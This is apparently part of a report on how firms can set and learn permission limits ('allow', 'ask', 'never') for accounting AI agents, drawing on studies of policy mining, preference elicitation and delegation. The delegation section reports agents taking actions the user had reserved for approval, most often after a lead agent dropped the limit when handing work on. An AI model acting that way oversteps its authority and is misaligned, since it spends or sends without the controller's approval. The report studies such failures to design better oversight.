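A *never* rule for payments works only if the software can identify which tools make payments. An agent may have dozens of tools from several vendors, with names that don't make it obvious which ones do. A tool called *update bill*, for instance, might change a due date or mark the bill as paid.

Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools by their effects, such as spending, sending or deleting. The model saw each tool's name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, it matched the full set of human labels for 69% and got the main effect right for 90%. When Yan simulated a *never* rule for each kind of action, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

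Asking the user about tools the model was unsure of cut the 14% only to 11%, because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it also gave five of them different action labels from one run to the next.

The test deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, and it wasn't about accounting software. A firm can avoid most of the problem because its accounting agent has a fairly short list of tools. Someone who knows the software can label them by hand in an afternoon, and any tool the vendor adds later can default to *ask* until that person has reviewed it. If one tool can do both harmless and serious things, the rule has to depend on the fields in each call as well as the tool's name.

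### Several policies at once

One invoice can fall under several policies. A $12,000 bill from a new supplier for a newly acquired subsidiary is subject to the delegation of authority, the rules for new suppliers and the subsidiary's coding guide.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested this kind of overlap with a method called COPAL. They generated 30 fictional companies with 882 policy rules and wrote 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. Nine chatbots handled 33.1% of the requests incorrectly. When five of the chatbots were tested on the same requirements one at a time, their error rates were 2% to 4%, compared with 16% to 49% for the combined requests.

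Longer requests were not much harder than shorter ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. Chatbots typically satisfied one policy and broke another. Most models did worst when one policy allowed an answer and another required a step first, such as verifying the customer. They often answered before taking the step.

COPAL chose policies likely to come up together in one request, but it worded the requests to invite particular mistakes, so the error rate of a third doesn't show how often errors occur in everyday use. It also tested what chatbots wrote, not what agents did with tools. Even so, the comparison suggests that if a firm gives a permission checker its whole policy manual but tests one policy at a time, the checker could pass every test and still fail on the $12,000 bill.

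Fixed code avoids this difficulty for approvals because it evaluates each rule separately and returns the most restrictive answer. It works less well when only part of a bill should be paid. If Firm A disputes one line of an invoice, a rule about disputes would hold the whole payment unless someone had written a rule for paying the rest.

### When agents hand work to one another

A limit can also get lost as work passes between agents. For *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 synthetic office tasks, 90 of them in finance, in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to check the week's supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue no payments until the user approved the batch. A model that saw only the request and the tool descriptions turned the request into the following policy, shown here under the labels *allow*, *ask* and *never*.

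| Action | Answer |
|---|---|
| Look up pending payments, purchase orders and receiving records | allow |
| Check for anomalies | allow |
| Draft the batch for approval | allow |
| Ask the user a question | allow |
| Issue the payments | ask |
| Email confirmations to suppliers | ask |
| Change the payments' status to "processing" | ask |
| Post the payments to the ledger | ask |
| Search the policy manual or read team announcements | never |

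This translation is good because it separates drafting from paying and covers the emails and status changes that a person might forget. The last row is stricter than most firms would want, since an agent that is unsure about a payment should be able to read the policy.

Xu and colleagues ran the tasks without enforcing such policies to see whether the agents would still keep to the user's limit. An agent working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. When supervisor agents delegated the work, the rate was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one layer of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The supervised groups also completed more tasks, so a firm that judged only by completed tasks would prefer them.

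Most limits were lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent left them out or weakened them while restating the task. Whether a lost limit was broken depended on the agent that received the work. In supervisor-led groups made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks on average. When Sol led the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%, although limits were lost about as often in both groups. Firms that use a strong model to direct cheap ones should test the whole group, because the lead model's own record may look excellent.

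Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. In the first, the policy stayed outside the group, and software checked every action against the original request. This reduced reserved actions for every combination of models and blocked at most 3.5% of the steps the tasks required. In the second, each agent passed the policy along with the work and could tighten it but not loosen it. This stopped all reserved actions but also blocked up to 54.5% of the required steps, because agents kept removing permissions that others would need later.

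Firm A should therefore keep its limits beside the payment tool, where no agent can rewrite them, and check every payment there, no matter how many agents have handled it. In the experiment, stopping to request approval counted as a success, and the software then approved every request automatically, whereas at Firm A the controller would have to decide whether to approve each one.

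## Can limits be learned from past approvals and corrections?

Whenever Firm A's controller decides on a payment, the approval system records the decision. After a year the firm has thousands of these records, which include many cases its written policies don't cover. The firm could therefore try using software to infer the agent's limits from the records instead of relying on the policies.

### How policy mining works

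In computer science, learning rules from past decisions is called policy mining. Most of the research concerns access to files and databases, but the method also applies to invoices. A mining program starts from a log in which each request has attributes, such as the requester's department, and an outcome. It searches for rules that accept the approved requests and reject the refused ones. Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues explain in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) that most programs score a set of rules on how well it fits the log and how complex it is. Without a penalty for complexity, a program could fit the log perfectly by writing a separate rule for every entry, but those rules would not help with the next request.

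The method of Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, first published in 2014, was to their knowledge the first for mining attribute-based rules from logs. It works in four steps:

1. Pick a log entry that no rule covers yet and describe it by its attributes.
2. Make the description more general by replacing particular values with relationships, such as "teaches this course".
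3. Repeat until the rules cover the whole log.
4. Merge and simplify the rules, and keep the best ones.

In their small example, the log shows a lecturer adding and reading marks for a course, and a teaching assistant adding marks for it. The program produces the rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read its marks. This rule lets the assistant read marks, although the log has no record of the assistant doing so. The guess was right, because the university's real policy had the same rule, but every mined rule involves a similar guess.

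Xu and Stoller score a set of rules as follows, and a lower score is better:

score = size of the rules + *w*₁ × (permissions granted but not in the log ÷ number of users) + *w*₂ × (share of log entries not covered)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each kind of misfit matters. The middle term is there because these logs list only the permissions people used, not refusals. Firm A's approval log is better because it also records what the controller turned down. But Xu and Stoller's rules can't express "under $5,000", so a firm would have to extend the method or sort amounts into bands.

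On synthetic logs that showed only 60% of the permissions in force, the mined policies overlapped with the original policies by 95% on average. But Xu and Stoller had generated those logs from tidy written rules, so there was always such a rule to find, which may not be true of a controller's decisions.

### Two rules that fit the same ten invoices

Suppose Firm A's log contains these ten decisions.

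| Invoice | Amount | Days supplier on file | Controller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | 140 | approved |
| 2 | $420 | 1,310 | approved |
| 3 | $1,150 | 210 | approved |
| 4 | $2,700 | 2,050 | approved |
| 5 | $3,800 | 900 | approved |
| 6 | $4,600 | 365 | approved |
| 7 | $4,900 | 97 | approved |
| 8 | $5,400 | 12 | refused |
| 9 | $7,250 | 60 | refused |
| 10 | $18,000 | 3 | refused |

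A simple penalty score might add one point for each condition in a rule and ten for each decision the rule gets wrong. "Approve everything" has no conditions but gets three decisions wrong, so it scores 30. "Approve if the amount is under $5,000" and "approve if the supplier has been on file for at least 90 days" each have one condition and get all ten decisions right, so both score 1.

Suppose a supplier that joined ten days ago sends a $3,000 invoice. The amount rule approves it and the 90-day rule refuses it. The choice matters because a fraudster's first invoice might look the same, but both rules fit the log equally well. They also disagree about a $12,000 bill from the box supplier, which the amount rule refuses and the 90-day rule approves.

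A rule that requires both conditions also fits the log, and it would block both of these invoices. It is the most cautious rule that fits, but the program drops it for a shorter one because the complexity penalty gives it a score of 2.

The numbers in the rules are equally uncertain. Any limit from $4,901 to $5,400 would fit the log, as would any minimum from 61 to 97 days. A longer log won't necessarily help. If large invoices always come from new suppliers, even ten thousand decisions won't show whether the controller is responding to the amount or to the new supplier. The controller could settle that by answering one question about the $3,000 invoice.

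### Requests nobody made

Real logs can omit most possible requests. Cotrini and colleagues tested their method on logs of employees' access requests at Amazon, which contained only about 7% of all possible requests. The mined policies correctly authorized at least 40% of later requests, and 80% in some cases. They wrongly approved fewer than 5% of the requests they should have refused, but only because Cotrini and colleagues had discarded any policy that did worse. Even 5% would be a high rate for approving false invoices.

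Cotrini and colleagues expect an administrator to review the mined rules and decide how to handle the groups of requests that the log barely covers. They do not want mining to replace the people who manage access.

In accounting, the gaps in the log are unlikely to be random. Employees don't submit bills they know the controller would refuse, so the log will contain few examples of the payments a firm most wants to stop. For example, it may contain no personal expenses because everyone knows the rule against them.

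Rules mined from a log can omit refusals even when the log contains them. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, ranked candidate rules in the two most common ways and kept only the top of each list. In all 24 tests, every rule they kept was a refusal, because approvals were rarer in their data and approval rules matched far fewer requests. In an invoice log, where refusals are rare, the same procedure could leave only rules that approve.

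They also point out that mined policies normally decide every request, usually by refusing any that no rule covers. A firm would want the agent to ask a person about those requests instead.

### Approval is not permission to act unattended

Even a complete log wouldn't show what the firm would let the agent do without review. When the controller reads an invoice and approves it, the log shows that the invoice was acceptable, but the controller might still have objected to the agent paying it without anyone reading it.

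People treat these as separate decisions when they have the choice. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether a personal assistant could share their data with various tools. The study was about privacy rather than accounting, but its four possible answers correspond closely to *allow*, *ask* and *never*.

| Tool | Yes, always | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | No, never |
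|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie database | 58.3% | 33.7% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Tax management | 22.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | 18.0% |

About three-quarters of the answers about banking were yes, but two-thirds of those came with a request to be asked again. An ordinary approval log would record only the yes. Software that turned each yes into an *allow* rule would have been wrong about most of them.

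A high approval rate can be a reason to keep reviewing. Suppose Firm A's controller approves 98% of the agent's postings and rejects the other 2% as duplicates. The agent's error rate is at least 2%, more than four times the 0.47% at which reviewing starts to pay for itself. The log helps to estimate the error rate, but the firm's tolerance also depends on what a review costs and how many errors later checks would catch, and neither figure is in the log.

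The estimate also depends on how carefully the controller looked. A controller who approves forty invoices in a minute leaves the same record as one who opens every attachment. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the tool didn't need, and warned participants that this could happen. When participants mistakenly thought the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A program that learned from those answers would treat these mistaken approvals as preferences.

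Reviews also affect which claims employees submit. If employees know the controller reads everything, they may hold back doubtful claims, and the approval rate will be higher than it would be if the reviews stopped.

### When practice departs from the written policy

A log may record careful decisions that still broke the rules. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) distinguishes an organization's documented authority from the authority people exercise in practice. One example, taken from earlier work, is a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's written consent above $500.

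Suppose Firm B, a charity, has a similar rule, under which the chair must consent to any payment above $500. Last year the treasurer made 20 such payments, and the charity has the chair's consent on file for only 8. A mining program would probably conclude that the treasurer can pay known suppliers any amount.

The chair may have agreed to the other 12 by phone, in which case the charity needs better records. The chair may have stopped caring about bills that small, in which case the board should raise the limit. Or the treasurer may have ignored the rule. The log looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that learned from it would repeat the practice on every bill, whichever explanation was true.

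Shariff proposes using the log, emails and other records to find who actually made each decision, then comparing that person with the approver named in the policy. The comparison shows how often the two differ and whether people exercise more or less authority than they have on paper. Timestamps can be misleading, because staff sometimes approve an urgent deal by phone and enter it in the system afterwards.

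Three people would have to sign off the result before anyone uses it to set an agent's permissions. A business manager would confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the records are complete, and someone from compliance or audit that the intended use is reasonable. Shariff hasn't tested the method, and three sign-offs would be excessive for a small charity. The business manager's check is still worth copying, because a gap between policy and practice often means the policy is out of date.

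### Two systems that learn from people's answers

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts whether a person will share a piece of data. It starts with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, which finds people with similar past answers and predicts that they will agree again. A language model then receives facts about the person, their past answers, and the most confident of these predictions as examples.

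The model was right 85.1% of the time, while always answering yes would have scored 69%. With no past answers, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always answering yes, but having the answers to one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%. When it answered only the quarter or so of requests it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time.

Those figures don't measure the hardest part of the problem, which is telling when a person wants to keep deciding. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out every answer that came with a request to ask again, which for banking was 62% of the answers. The model can guess which way a settled preference goes, but it still approved 15% of the requests that people had said they would never allow.

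*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that tries to learn when to check in with a developer. A simple statistical formula combines 13 features of each proposed action, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones, into a score between 0 and 1. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but are listed for the developer to inspect afterwards, and those below 0.20 wait for approval. Fixed prohibitions apply first, and the developer can withdraw trust from one type of change without resetting trust in the others.

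The middle band could suit an accounting agent that posts entries in an open month, because someone can reverse a bad entry the next morning, but it would be wrong for payments. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action can be undone, which for an accounting agent may matter more than any of the 13 features.

Hedwig also keeps corrections separate from approvals. It stores a correction as a note that guides the agent's later work, and uses approvals and refusals to train the formula. Accounting software should do the same. If a bookkeeper moves a cost from office supplies to packaging, the software learns the right account, much as Xero's does, but the correction doesn't show whether the bookkeeper wants to see the next entry.

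There is little evidence yet that the learning works. The demonstration started from 14 synthetic decisions. A separate test gave Hedwig 20 synthetic decisions from each of two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive, and replayed them three times, which added no new information. Hedwig then made 11 changes to a small program for each developer. For the cautious developer, it checked in six times, including all four times that an AI judge considered necessary. Claude Code, working from written instructions, checked in on two of those four occasions. For the permissive developer, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did, while the judge considered no check-ins necessary. Each test ran once, and no real developers took part.

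Hedwig's approval-rate rule is a poor fit for accounting. Hedwig checks in less often if the developer approved at least 90% of the decisions in its starting history. The controller who rejects 2% of postings as duplicates would easily meet that threshold, even though Firm A loses money whenever it skips those reviews.

### Borrowing from other firms

Firm B has only about forty invoices a year, so its log will stay short for a long time. A vendor with thousands of customers could supplement that log with data on what similar organizations allow.

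In Wu and colleagues' study, adding other people's choices to a person's own history raised the model's accuracy only from 84.4% to 85.1%. Participants mostly agreed about sharing their music history and hobbies, but they disagreed sharply about account credentials, payment methods and bank details. Predictions based on other people's choices were therefore least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. When such a prediction was wrong, the language model tended to make the same error.

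Suppose most charities in the vendor's data let their agents pay known suppliers up to $5,000 without human approval. Many of them may have a bookkeeper who checks supplier statements every month. Firm B doesn't, and its later checks catch only about a fifth of errors. If it copied the $5,000 limit, it would be adopting one that is safe only with controls it lacks.

Facts learned from other customers are safer to reuse than their limits. If hundreds of organizations pay a supplier into one bank account and an invoice to Firm B lists a different one, Firm B should look into it whatever its risk tolerance. The vendor can also use other customers' limits to decide what to ask. For example, it can tell the treasurer that most small charities review a new supplier's first payment and ask whether Firm B wants to do the same.

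A similar error can occur within a single firm. One participant in Wu's study readily shared data about travel, health and smart-home devices but refused to do so for finance, shopping and social apps. The model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time, probably because it applied the permissive answers to the strict areas and vice versa. Similarly, a firm's approval of a thousand account codes doesn't show whether it would let an agent change bank details.

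### Proposing rules and finding cases to ask about

A log is more reliable as a source of suggestions. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes LANTERN, a tool that mines rules with an improved version of Xu and Stoller's method. A language model then rewrites the rules in plain language so that managers can check and correct them. The model also writes the code that reads the log files, but the rules themselves come from the mining algorithm. Kumar and colleagues tested LANTERN on synthetic data.

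A plain-language summary of a rule helps but can omit a condition, so Firm A should show its controller the exact rule, with invoices on both sides of its limit. For the amount rule, the screen might list the seven approvals and three refusals that the rule matches, then the $3,000 invoice from the ten-day-old supplier, with a note that the log contains nothing like it. The firm should then ask, "May the agent do this before anyone has looked?" rather than "Is this how you decide?", because the second question is only about how the controller approves invoices.

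The log can also show where to look for problems. Xu and Stoller's program flags permissions that only weak, rarely used rules can explain, because they may be mistakes. A person then decides whether the permission was wrong, the data was wrong or the alarm was false. At Firm A, the same check might flag a single approved payment to a supplier in a country where the firm does no other business.

Conflicts between the log and the firm's *never* rules are especially useful because they can show that a rule is too broad. A firm that learns some limits from approvals will probably still write its prohibitions by hand, as Hedwig's users do. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that people and language models often write prohibitions too broadly. One of the two researchers and three Claude models each read the prose of five public access policies and turned its restrictions into prohibitions. When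 the prose stated a restriction explicitly, such as "only X may do this", 50% to 70% of the resulting prohibitions blocked something that the full policy allowed.

One sentence allowed only the sales department to send, view or search invoices, but another rule let auditors read them. All four versions of the prohibition would have blocked the auditors. In the two policies that contained explicit restrictions, the unchecked lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies permitted. Other prohibitions blocked nothing. One applied only to registered private recipients, and the system had none.

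Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found these faults by testing every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. Firm A can't list every possible invoice, but it can replay its past approvals against each *never* rule and ask the controller about any approvals the rule would have blocked. If a rule blocks nothing in the log, someone should check that the supplier status or account it refers to exists.

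A rule can be wrong even when a check finds no problems. If a prohibition wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them about half the time. Past approvals can also reveal more conflicts than a controller has time to resolve, so the firm has to choose which to ask about first.

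## What should the agent ask, and whom?

Firm A's controller may have only an hour to answer questions about the agent, and the form of each question affects the answer. Someone could ask the controller for a rule covering all supplier payments, a verdict on one invoice, a dollar limit, or the number of review hours worth spending to stop one duplicate payment. The four answers may be inconsistent.

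### Asking for a rule for each category

The quickest way for the agent to learn an organization's risk tolerance is to name a category of action, such as paying suppliers, and ask whether the rule should be *allow*, *ask* or *never*. A handful of answers then covers everything the agent does. In August 2026 Yan tested rules like these on 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background.

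Each person supervised a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approving every action:** 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions themselves.
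- **Automatic review:** a model allowed 8 actions in advance and left the other 10, including all the overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Own rules:** 35 people first chose *allow*, *ask* or *never* for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They then decided on whatever their *ask* rules sent back to them.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those with automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20 percentage points behind those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points behind those with automatic review (3 to 26). The gap with automatic review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

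Of the 140 rules, 114 were *ask*, 16 were *never* and 10 were *allow*, so the rules settled very little in advance. In this group, *never* rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions and *allow* rules let 15 run. The other 199 became requests for approval, and people approved 133 of them. The table shows how often each group approved each kind of overreach when asked.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
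|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
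| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The trial can't show why the rule writers approved more, and the comparison is slightly uneven because they saw only the actions that their own *ask* rules covered. Broad categories probably explain some of the *ask* rules. Spending included both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so neither *allow* nor *never* suited both. *Never* rules blocked 11 required actions. But 23 of the 35 people also chose *ask* for reading private information, where every action was overreach.

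Writing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules (129 seconds in total, against 142 for approving everything). People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The participants were consumers supervising a pretend day with no money at stake. A controller who knows the suppliers might write firmer rules or refuse more requests. Yan also recruited the last participants for the rule-writing group only, so random assignment didn't cover everyone. That doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gaps were larger among the first 94 participants, at 25 and 19 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

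A controller who answers "ask" for every category has mostly postponed the decision. The firm should follow up with "What would you look at, and what would make you refuse?" If the controller would check that the supplier's bank details haven't changed, software can check that instead. Yan also suggests showing people how often a rule would interrupt them. A controller who wants the agent to ask about every invoice over $1,000 may reconsider after learning that this means 40 requests a week, which take four hours to review at six minutes each.

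### Judging particular invoices

The firm can instead show the controller an invoice and ask whether the agent could have posted it before anyone reviewed it. People notice things in a real case that they wouldn't think to put in a rule. In an experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A controller might similarly insist on approving every payment abroad, then say the agent could pay the monthly software subscription from Ireland without approval. The firm should show the controller both answers and ask which is wrong, because either could be the mistake.

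Cases also capture context that categories miss. *PrivacySIM* (2026) notes that people in Wu and colleagues' study would share the same type of data, such as location, with one app but not another.

Like a log of approvals, though, a single case can't show which circumstance mattered, so the firm should use pairs of invoices that differ in only one circumstance. A single case can also lead the controller to underestimate a risk, because they picture the agent posting one invoice when the rule may cover a thousand.

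The case should also state what happens if the agent is wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they care whether they can undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what happened. A controller would want to know whether the month is still open and whether any money has left the bank.

### Searching for a dollar limit

If only the amount is in question, the firm can find the limit by repeatedly halving a range. It starts with $0 to $50,000 and asks whether the agent may post a $25,000 invoice unattended. The answer shows which half contains the limit, and the next question is about the middle of that half. After six questions, the range is $50,000 / 2⁶, or about $780, wide.

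The table shows this search for a controller whose true limit is $6,000, first with every answer right and then with a wrong answer to the first question.

| Question | All answers right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000: no | $25,000: yes |
| 2 | $12,500: no | $37,500: no |
| 3 | $6,250: no | $31,250: no |
| 4 | $3,125: yes | $28,125: no |
| 5 | $4,688: yes | $26,563: no |
| 6 | $5,469: yes | $25,781: no |
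| Range left | $5,469 to $6,250 | $25,000 to $25,781 |

One wrong answer makes the limit four times too high, even though the other five are correct. A mistake on a later question usually causes a smaller error because the range is already narrower.

If the controller makes a single mistake, the true limit falls outside the range. Every later answer then narrows the range toward the amount the controller got wrong, which stays as one end of the final range. The firm can catch the mistake by asking again about both ends, preferably on another day. In the example, the controller would refuse $25,000 the second time.

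Correcting a mistake without going back takes more questions. With *q* questions there are 2^*q* possible sets of answers. Each of the 64 possible results accounts for *q* + 1 of them, one with no mistake and one for each question the controller could get wrong. So 64(*q* + 1) can't exceed 2^*q*, and the firm needs at least ten questions instead of six. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) reviews decades of mathematical work on such searches. *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures* (Rivest, Meyer and colleagues) gives a method for *n* possible values and up to *E* wrong answers that needs log₂ *n* + *E* log₂ log₂ *n* questions, plus a term that depends only on *E*. Finer limits therefore take few extra questions, even when people make mistakes.

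The right limit also depends on the supplier and the account, which is a larger problem. If the agent asks about "a $6,000 invoice", the controller will probably picture one from a familiar supplier, and the answer may not hold for a new supplier or a legal settlement. If Firm A has 300 suppliers and 40 accounts, finding a limit for every combination would take 72,000 questions. Sorting the suppliers into three groups and the accounts into four would reduce this to 72 questions, which would still take more than an hour at a minute each.

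### Weighing review hours against missed errors

A finance chief could instead answer "How many hours of review would you spend to stop one duplicate $3,800 invoice?" The answer converts into a break-even error rate. If a review takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, and catches 80% of errors, then catching one error takes 0.1 / (0.8*p*) hours, where *p* is the agent's error rate. Someone who would spend 20 hours should stop reviewing once the error rate falls below 0.1 / (0.8 × 20), or about 0.6%. For someone who would spend 100 hours, the threshold is about 0.1%.

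The answer also shows how far a person's caution differs from what the firm's costs justify. Firm A's reviews cost $6 each, or $60 an hour, and an unreviewed duplicate costs it $1,610 on average, so about 27 hours is justified on its own figures. A finance chief who answers 100 hours would spend $6,000 of staff time to avoid losing $3,800. There may be a good reason, such as fear of fraud, and the firm should ask what it is.

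Few people have any feel for error rates this low, and the person who answers this question may not be the one who does the reviewing. But the question at least concerns the firm's daily work, unlike Howard's question about a 50-50 gamble.

Asking about familiar amounts seems to help. In a 1968 study reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), C. S. Spetzler reports 36 interviews about investment risk at one company. After the first round, the executives asked for investments a tenth of the size, and Spetzler settled on $300,000, a common amount there, and $5 million, which came up a few times a year. In the second round, each executive ranked five investments at each level before giving any numbers and could change earlier answers. This almost eliminated the effect of question order. A firm could do the same by showing a few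 trade-offs side by side and letting people revise their answers.

### Which questions are worth asking?

A question is worth asking if some answer would change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard formula from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

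Firm A might wonder whether the agent could post invoices under $1,000 without review when the supplier has been on file for less than 90 days. A person now reviews each of these invoices, which costs $6. The firm thinks there is a 70% chance that the controller would accept unattended posting. If so, the firm saves $6 on each invoice the agent posts unattended. If not, assume that each one does $20 of harm.

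If the agent doesn't ask, switching to *allow* is worth 0.7 × $6 − 0.3 × $20, or −$1.80 per invoice, so the firm should keep reviewing. If the agent asks, the firm switches only after a "yes", for an expected saving of 0.7 × $6, or $4.20 per invoice. With 200 such invoices a year, the answer is worth $840. With three a year, it is worth $12.60, which is less than the cost of 15 minutes of the controller's time, even at $60 an hour.

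By the same reasoning, a seventh halving question would be worthless if Firm A never receives invoices between $5,469 and $6,250.

Dong and colleagues had agents use this calculation to decide when to ask a user questions in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The agents estimated the probabilities themselves, but a firm can take the number of affected invoices from its log.

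Asking whatever would most reduce uncertainty, a common alternative, can waste questions because the most uncertain point may not affect what the agent does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared several approaches on household tasks with simulated users. Their agent, which reasoned about the value of each question, satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences. An agent specially trained to seek clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer, so a firm shouldn't assume that an agent will know when to ask just because it reasons for longer.

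In a separate test on ambiguous questions, asking first often didn't help when users could easily correct the agent afterwards. The same is probably true of draft entries, but not of payments.

The firm also needs to know when to stop asking questions. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) stops when the expected loss from acting on what is already known falls below a preset amount. Its method picks the most valuable single question each time. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that this can go wrong because it ignores later questions. For example, learning that the controller treats a new subsidiary differently may not change any decision until someone asks how.

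### Interviews run by a language model

A language model can ask the questions itself. Li and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or made-up cases for them to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a description or labeled examples instead of being interviewed. It covered three subjects: which articles participants would read, when stealing bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept.

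Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's written descriptions in all three subjects, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The email task is the closest to accounting policy because it involves technical rules with many exceptions. On that task, only the made-up cases led to significantly better predictions than asking nothing, and written descriptions led to slightly worse ones. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

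Later results are less encouraging. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 people for about an hour each and another model predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The second model was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones.

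For 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues checked, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the other options, so a more capable model reading it would have gained little. People had described their values and habits in general terms, which didn't reveal how they would settle a particular conflict. Su and colleagues recommend using short scenarios that closely resemble the decision, and asking people what they have done rather than what they believe. Their fixed questions partly followed this advice but didn't improve the predictions, so the advice is still untested.

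Longer answers don't necessarily help either. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that an AI interviewer drew longer and deeper answers from consumers than a fixed questionnaire did, but predictions based on those answers were no more accurate.

Interviews about software requirements are closer to what a firm needs. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites a test of six models in which free-form chats often missed unstated requirements and opened with generic questions. *LLMREI* (2025) tested an interviewing chatbot in 33 simulated interviews. The researchers consider it most useful for early rounds with many people and would keep human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases.

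Firm A could have a model interview all its clerks, but it should give the model past invoices and a list of limits to settle, rather than telling it to find out how cautious everyone is. It should also hold back thirty past cases and use them to test whether the resulting rules predict people's decisions better than always guessing the most common decision.

### Who speaks for the organization?

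Several people at or around a firm can answer questions about the agent, but they know different things and have different interests.

| Person | What to ask about | Why the answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | which suppliers send duplicates, how long a review takes, unwritten exceptions | the clerk's job may depend on the reviews |
| Controller | particular invoices, accounts and closing dates | the controller gets the blame for errors but not for wasted hours |
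| Finance chief | review hours against missed errors | the finance chief rarely sees an invoice |
| Board | *never* rules and the largest acceptable loss from one fault | the board sees only summaries |
| Outside accountant | tax rules and mistakes seen at other clients | the accountant isn't risking their own money and may have to clean up the errors |

A clerk may know more than anyone about how the agent goes wrong, but can't accept a loss on the firm's behalf. The delegation of authority should show who can. An outside accountant can advise on a limit but shouldn't set it unless the client has agreed to that in writing.

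At Firm B the treasurer does the work of the clerk, the controller and the finance chief. A volunteer tired of reviewing invoices has a reason to favor a high limit, so the chair should answer questions about how much donated money the charity could bear to lose.

### When people disagree

The people the agent asks are likely to disagree. Spetzler found that attitudes to risk varied greatly within one company. Even among its seven top executives, one insisted on judging investments purely by their average return, while the others wanted better odds. Spetzler concluded that, without a stated policy, departments probably applied different standards and managers probably dropped many risky proposals early.

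About six months after the first interviews, the top executives gave answers fairly consistent with their earlier ones, but the middle managers Spetzler retested did not. These managers had seen a report of everyone's answers and had moved toward the average. A firm should therefore collect people's answers separately, before anyone sees what the others said.

The agent should then find out what the disagreement is about. If Firm A's controller wants to review every invoice above $2,000 and the finance chief only those above $10,000, the controller might think the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and the finance chief 0.1%. Checking a sample of invoices would help settle that. They may also be picturing different suppliers, in which case both limits could be right.

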